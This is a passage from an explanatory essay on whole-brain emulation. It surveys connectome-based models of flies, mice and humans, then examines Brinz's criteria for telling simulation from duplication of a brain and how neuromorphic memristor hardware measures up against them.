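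Adding a walking body therefore gave little further evidence that the brain model was right, though this doesn't undermine the 164 predictions about the fly's brain, which didn't depend on a trained body. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley told The Transmitter that researchers can now ask whether a randomly connected network would produce the same behaviour as their connectome. This would be a useful check on any similar project, including *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which used the fly's whole-brain connectome to control a virtual fly's movements.

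Better maps should help. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If local circuits control much of a fly's behaviour, a model of the brain alone leaves out a large part of what produces it.

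The largest detailed map of a mouse's brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and contains 523 million synapses. Researchers also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex, so they can compare it with the structure. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of the visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. It reproduced neurons' average firing rates and their stronger responses to certain directions of movement, but a later study found that its electrical currents didn't match recordings until the modellers adjusted its connections.

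Another group trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings, and it predicted how neurons would respond to new videos. The network contained no map of the neurons' connections, so accurate predictions alone would make it a simulation, not an emulation.

Getting enough data about the brain is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of the whole mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A leading AI chip of 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so four to seven of them could hold the model, although exchanging data between chips would slow it down. A map detailed enough to build the model from is much harder to obtain. Its images would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. No one can record activity across the whole brain at once either, because light scatters too much for microscopes to see individual neurons deep inside it.

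Researchers therefore want to learn to predict neurons' activity from their structure, and they need small animals in which they can measure both. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* mentions a preliminary dataset that combines the activity and structure of one young zebrafish's brain.

**The human.** The largest detailed map of human brain tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When researchers released it, they had checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells by hand. The model with 86 billion neurons, called the Digital Twin Brain, instead uses brain scans to estimate how many neurons each region has and how strongly the regions are connected. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, which took between one and two minutes to calculate each second of activity. After training, its predictions of how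 people would rate emotional pictures had a correlation of 0.655 with their actual ratings. But the model's individual connections don't correspond to those in any person's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues found no model of any species that scored highly on all the features they rated. Researchers don't know which features matter most, so they can't yet say how much detail a faithful emulation would need.

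### Duplicating a brain

Johannes Brinz argues in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that even if researchers overcame all these problems, an ordinary computer running a perfect model of a brain would only simulate it, because the computer would reproduce the brain's mathematics but not its physical properties.

His main example is a model of a forest fire. Each square of a grid contains a tree, a burning tree or a gap. At each step, a tree next to a burning one catches fire, and a burning tree becomes a gap. A row of six squares might change like this:

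1. tree, tree, fire, tree, gap, tree
2. tree, fire, gap, fire, gap, tree
3. fire, gap, gap, gap, gap, tree
4. gap, gap, gap, gap, gap, tree

The last tree survives because the fire can't cross the gap beside it. A laptop that runs these rules simulates a forest fire, but nothing in the laptop burns. Brinz then imagines students who put candles on a chessboard, and light and remove them by hand according to the rules. The candles really burn, but the fire spreads only because the students spread it. If the students use matches placed close together, the heat from each match lights the next. The matches duplicate the forest fire because they share both its relevant properties and the process that makes it spread.

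To apply this standard to brains, Brinz uses a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which has a million neurons and half a billion synapses. From its equations and the processes they describe, he derives six criteria for duplicating a brain:

1. It has vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce electrical pulses.
3. The activity depends on moving ions, which are charged atoms or molecules.
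4. Dopamine and enzymes affect the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change with use, over both short and long periods.
6. The parts are connected in the right way.

An ordinary processor running a brain model meets none of these. Its memory holds numbers that represent voltages, pulses and dopamine, but no part of it behaves electrically like a particular neuron. The memory cells that represent two connected model neurons are in no closer physical contact than any others.

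Brinz adds that the stored numbers don't vary in the way the brain's quantities do. In a brain, a stronger signal involves more of some physical quantity, such as a larger current or more frequent pulses. In simple binary code, 3 is 011, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101, where a 1 might be a charged memory cell. When the stored value for a neuron's activity rises from 3 to 4, all three cells change, leaving one charged instead of two. When it rises from 4 to 5, only one cell changes.

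One reply is that the pattern of cells has a higher-level property, the number it represents (here 4), which rises and falls correctly. Brinz answers that what the pattern represents depends on a code that people chose. This answer resembles Lerchner's claim that computation needs an observer and has the same weakness, because 100 functions as one more than 011 in the circuits whether or not anybody is watching. The processor still fails the six criteria, though, because it has no neuron-like parts.

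### Neuromorphic chips

Engineers model neuromorphic hardware on the nervous system. Some neuromorphic chips are digital, but others use the physical behaviour of their circuits to do what neurons do. In 1991, Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a silicon circuit that responded to an electric current with a pattern of pulses like that of a neuron in the cortex, though its voltages were about ten times as large.

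Engineers can use memristors, components whose conductance depends on the current that has already passed through them, as artificial synapses. Suppose two artificial neurons send signals of 0.2 and 0.3 volts through memristors with conductances of 5 and 2 millisiemens. The currents are 0.2 × 5 = 1 milliamp and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 milliamps. If both currents flow into the same wire, it carries 1.6 milliamps, so the circuit has added the two weighted signals without using binary numbers. Doubling one memristor's conductance would double its current.

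The six criteria give quite different results for the two kinds of hardware.

| Criterion | Ordinary processor running a brain model | Analogue silicon chip with memristors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron-like and synapse-like parts | No | Partly, but in far smaller numbers |
| Electrical pulses | No, only numbers that represent them | Yes, if its circuits are designed to produce them |
| Moving ions | No | Not in ordinary circuits, which move electrons |
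| Dopamine and enzymes | No | No |
| Change with use | No, only in stored numbers | Yes |
| The right connections | No, only in the program | Possible for small networks |

Other devices can meet the criteria that this chip fails. Some designs process information with ions. In 2020, researchers connected an artificial synapse to living cells, and dopamine from the cells changed the synapse's conductance. Brinz concludes that existing technology can meet each criterion separately, except perhaps the last, but that no neuromorphic computer comes close to meeting all six.

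His evidence for the first criterion is weaker than it looks. He cites SpiNNaker2, a system with up to ten million hardware "neurons", about as many as an adult zebrafish has. But these are digital processor cores, which by his own argument only calculate what neurons would do.

He also allows a looser kind of duplication, of the brain's computations rather than its biology. The machine can use any physical quantities, provided that they rise and fall with the quantities in the model and that its parts are connected as the model requires. A machine made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys can therefore duplicate a very simple neural network. A small neuromorphic chip with memristors could too, but an ordinary processor couldn't. By this standard, the processor fails because of how its parts are arranged and not because it is made of silicon, since that chip may be made of silicon too.

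Duplicating the brain's biology is more demanding, but it still isn't emulation in Fetzer's sense. Brinz counts an artificial heart made of metal and ceramics as a duplicate of a human heart, because it has the properties that matter for pumping blood. He also counts a small heart printed from human cells, which has the right tissue and anatomy but can't pump. Each is a duplicate under a different model of what a heart is.

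Brinz's six criteria likewise depend on the model he started from. Izhikevich and Edelman's equations include dopamine but not nitric oxide, so dopamine is on his list and nitric oxide isn't. A model that described synapses only by their strength would give a shorter list, which a silicon chip could meet more easily. Brinz accepts this and describes his list as a demonstration of the method, not the final set of criteria.

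According to this model, an all-electronic silicon chip can't duplicate a brain, because it has no dopamine and doesn't work by moving ions, but a machine that combined silicon with ions, dopamine and enzymes might. If cognition depends heavily on the properties of living cells, Chirimuuta expects neuromorphic engineering to move in this direction, which will require merging with synthetic biology.
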